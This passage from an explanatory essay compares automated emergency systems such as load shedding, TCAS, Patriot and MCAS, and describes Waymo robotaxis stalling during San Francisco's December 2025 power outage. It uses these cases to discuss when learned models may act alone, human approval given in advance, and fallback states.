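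Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors show a high angle and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

### What separates the two groups

| System | Trigger | Effect of a false alarm | Sensing | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Low frequency | Some customers lose power, usually briefly | Separate relays at many substations | Operators restore power afterwards |
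| Auto GCAS | Predicted impact with almost no time left | A sudden but usually harmless pull-up | Navigation data and a terrain map, with checks for errors | The pilot can override it or switch it off |
| TCAS | An aircraft 35 seconds away or less at high altitude | Usually a small change of height | Signals exchanged between aircraft | Pilots control the aircraft, but the rules tell them to comply |
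| Patriot, 2003 | A flight path resembling one of many missiles | Death of a friendly crew | Radar, plus identification signals that could fail | The crew could hold fire, but had little time and trusted the system |
| MCAS, original version | One high reading, with flaps up and autopilot off | A repeated push towards the ground | One sensor | Using the switches could leave the tail too hard to move |

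MCAS was unsafe even though it had a narrow trigger and simple logic, which make a system easier to test. Its designers underestimated how much harm a false reading could cause and how hard the system would be to override. Redundant sensors would have prevented the false readings from activating it, and a better override might have let the pilots recover.

The Patriot's trigger depended on identifying an object, which is harder than measuring a frequency or the distance to the ground. Firing was also irreversible, so a false alarm could kill the people the system was meant to protect. The three trusted systems usually prevent a disaster with an action whose effects people can tolerate.

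Urgency is a good reason to automate a grave action only when a false alarm would do tolerable harm or the evidence for acting is very strong. If neither is true, the organisation should look for a less harmful response that gains time. For example, an air-defence battery facing a missile that homes in on radar signals might switch off its radar, although this could leave it unable to detect other threats.

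### Which conditions a learned model can meet

A company can use a simple rule to restrict when a learned model may act. On the gas main, the rule could let the model close a valve only after the pressure falls below a set value. The company can also add independent sensors and a physical switch that disconnects the model. The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the action taken, so engineers can estimate that harm without understanding the model.

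Simple, testable logic is the hardest condition to meet. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some neural networks for drone collision avoidance gave acceptable advice across whole ranges of speeds, distances and angles. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons and five inputs. A large language model has billions of parameters and accepts almost any text, so nobody can check it this way. The practical alternative is to place a simple monitor between the model and the equipment, as in bounded mode.

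Adding a second model may provide less protection than adding a second sensor. Ghanem gives the probability that a fault escapes two systems as

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where *b* is the first system's chance of making an error in each situation, *t* is the second's chance of missing it, E is the average over all situations, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both do badly in the same ones. Suppose two models each fail in 20% of hard cases and never in easy ones, and 10% of cases are hard. Each fails 2% of the time overall. If their failures were spread independently, both would fail in 0.04% of cases, but because the hard cases are the same for both, the figure is 0.4%. Emergencies are likely to be among those hard cases.

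A learned model can still help before the final seconds. It might recognise a developing leak from small changes that a simple pressure valve would miss, and recommend closing the valve while an operator has time to investigate. The valve would still close automatically if the pressure collapsed.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage caused a surge in these requests. The backlog delayed responses and added to the congestion, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

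Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., according to The Voice of San Francisco. City officials cited company data showing 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

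Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A small team can support a large fleet if cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time. About eight will need it at any moment, and almost never more than 20 if their problems are independent. If an outage raises the share to 10%, 80 cars will need help at once, more than 70 people could handle even if they were all on duty and had no other cars to help. Approval would come too late for many cars, however competent the assistants were, because the same emergency caused all the requests.

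The stalled cars then made the problem worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting requests could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

Waymo's hotline for first responders, a second human safeguard, failed at the same time. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed these delays to the same surge in requests for help. A company that counts remote assistance and an emergency hotline as separate protections should therefore check whether one event could overwhelm both.

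Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the outage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had designed the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had fewer cars. It kept this human check, which had worked in smaller outages, without making sure it would work in a larger one.

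Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages, trained more of its hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact a remote worker. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo would not say how many cars each remote worker supports or when it would increase its capacity.

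### Approval in advance

Waymo's new instruction moves the human decision earlier. A person decides that there is a regional outage and that cars may treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking for approval at each crossing. Load shedding has long worked the same way. People decide in advance which blocks of customers will lose power first, and relays disconnect them when there is no time for a person to decide.

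The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for air taxis. Regulators and operators would specify which decisions software may make alone, which need confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency and explain afterwards. The software would record the information it had, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice.

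For the gas main, the head of operations could approve a rule for earthquakes, which may destroy one of the two sensors that normally have to agree. If the national earthquake network confirms strong shaking nearby, then for the next two hours the system could close valves 12 to 19 on the evidence of a single pressure sensor. It still could not reopen them. Engineers would review every closure before they used the rule again.

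Such a rule needs its own protection against false alarms. A remote worker who wrongly approves one car's crossing affects one junction, but a mistaken instruction to a whole fleet could affect hundreds at once. The company can reduce this risk by requiring an independent report of the emergency, such as confirmation from the electricity company, and by sending the instruction to a few cars first if there is time. The instruction should also expire automatically.

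Rules approved in advance can restrict an AI system's authority in an emergency as well as extend it. A California law lets first responders require driverless cars to leave or avoid an emergency area, even if the cars may normally drive there. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law also requires companies to answer within 30 seconds, and that Waymo's hotline had clearly failed to do so during the outage.

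### Cases nobody foresaw

Whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every situation in which a machine will apply it. Britain's load-shedding plan worked as intended in 2019, but it also cut off Newcastle Airport. Some trains around London shut down when the grid frequency fell. Several needed a technician to restart them, so passengers were stranded long after the power returned.

According to Claims Journal, one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A rule to follow an officer's signals would have covered the first part, but not what to do once the car could no longer see the officer.

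A rule for one emergency may also be no help in the next. Permission to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, for example, doesn't help a car judge whether the water ahead is too deep. During a storm that same month, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

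Machines therefore need a fallback state they can reach without help. A car that cannot contact a remote worker should, where possible, leave the traffic lane before it waits. Smith writes that a car should arguably count as SAE Level 3 if it pauses in a lane where a human driver would not, because it still depends on a person to deal with the situation.

An operator can test how much its self-driving cars depend on remote help by disconnecting that help in a simulation of an earthquake, a flood or a citywide power cut, then counting how many cars reach a safe place and how many block a road. The exercise should also include the hotline and the crews who recover stranded cars. If the cars can handle the cases the rules cover without help, the few people available can concentrate on the cases nobody planned for.
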